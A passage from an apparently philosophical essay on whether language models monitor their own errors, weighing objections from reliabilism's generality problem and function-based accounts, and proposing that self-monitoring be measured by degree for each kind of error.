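A model's reliability depends on which cases we include. Conee and Feldman raised a well-known version of this problem against Goldman's theory, as Winning describes. Suppose you look out of a window on a foggy night and see a friend under a street light. You formed your belief that your friend is there by seeing at night, by seeing in a well-lit place and by seeing through fog. Some of these processes are reliable and others aren't, and Goldman's theory gives no rule for choosing among them.

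The share of errors a model catches depends on which questions are used to test it. Suppose a model catches 90% of its arithmetic slips and 10% of its misreadings. It would catch 74% of its errors on questions where 80% of them are slips, but only 26% where 80% are misreadings. The same model would therefore meet a 50% standard on the first set of questions and miss it on the second.

Appealing to function doesn't avoid the problem. In one of Winning's examples, mice have evolved hearing that is especially sensitive to the noise of a particular hawk, and then the hawks become almost silent. Whether a mouse's hearing malfunctions when it misses one of these hawks depends on whether its function is to detect hawks or to detect noisy hawks. Similarly, if training taught a model to catch arithmetic slips, it isn't clear whether its error detection malfunctions when it fails to notice a misread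 question, or whether noticing misreadings is not its function.

Net gain in accuracy has a different weakness, because it depends on how accurate the first answers were. With the repair rate of 20% and spoil rate of 5% from the earlier example, revision gains 7.5 points if the model starts at 50% accuracy but loses 2.5 points if it starts at 90%. If a net gain were the criterion, the model could stop counting as monitoring just because the questions got easier. Net gain also depends on how well the model fixes errors, not just how well it finds them.

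The last objection is that any numerical line is arbitrary, since nothing important changes when a model goes from catching 49% of its errors to catching 51%. A speed limit is also somewhat arbitrary, but its purpose still gives us reasons to set it at 30 and not 80.

Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and the model flags 10% of its right answers as doubtful. If it also flags half of its wrong answers, about 5.8% of the answers it doesn't flag are wrong. If it flags 90% of its wrong answers, that falls to about 1.2%. The lower rate may be good enough for someone checking homework but not for someone calculating drug doses. A cut-off for error sensitivity can therefore be a sensible requirement for a particular use without marking the point where monitoring begins.

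### Monitoring by degree

These objections are much less serious if monitoring comes in degrees and we measure it separately for each kind of error. We would then ask how well a model monitors arithmetic slips, misread questions or false beliefs, and how readily it revises answers when its confidence is low.

Some evidence suggests that this division matters. In Cacioli's tests, Gemma 2's efficiency was 0.275 on questions about popular culture but 0.079 on science and technology, the weakest subject for all four models. Human participants in Niessen and colleagues' study also caught far more of their errors under one rule than under the other.

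The obvious risk is that almost anything would then count as monitoring to some degree, including the model that only recognises hard questions. Two yes-or-no conditions would prevent this:

- The model's response must depend on the error itself. With the problem and the rest of the trace held fixed, it must doubt or change a wrong step more often than a right one.
- The response must affect what the model does next, so an internal signal that never leads to a check or a change doesn't count.

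A model that met both conditions would be monitoring that kind of error, and its hit and false-alarm rates would measure how well it did so. Someone choosing a model for a particular job could still require a certain detection rate, a net gain or a match with human performance.

This approach lets a model qualify even if it misses most of its errors, as the smoke alarm comparison rightly does, but it keeps the high standard's main demand that the correlation not come only from difficulty. It doesn't settle how finely to divide the kinds of error. "Arithmetic slips" could mean all wrong calculations, wrong multiplications or only wrong carries, and a model might do well on one of these and badly on another. Researchers can test whether a division is useful by checking whether the rates they measure on one set of errors hold for new errors of the same kind.
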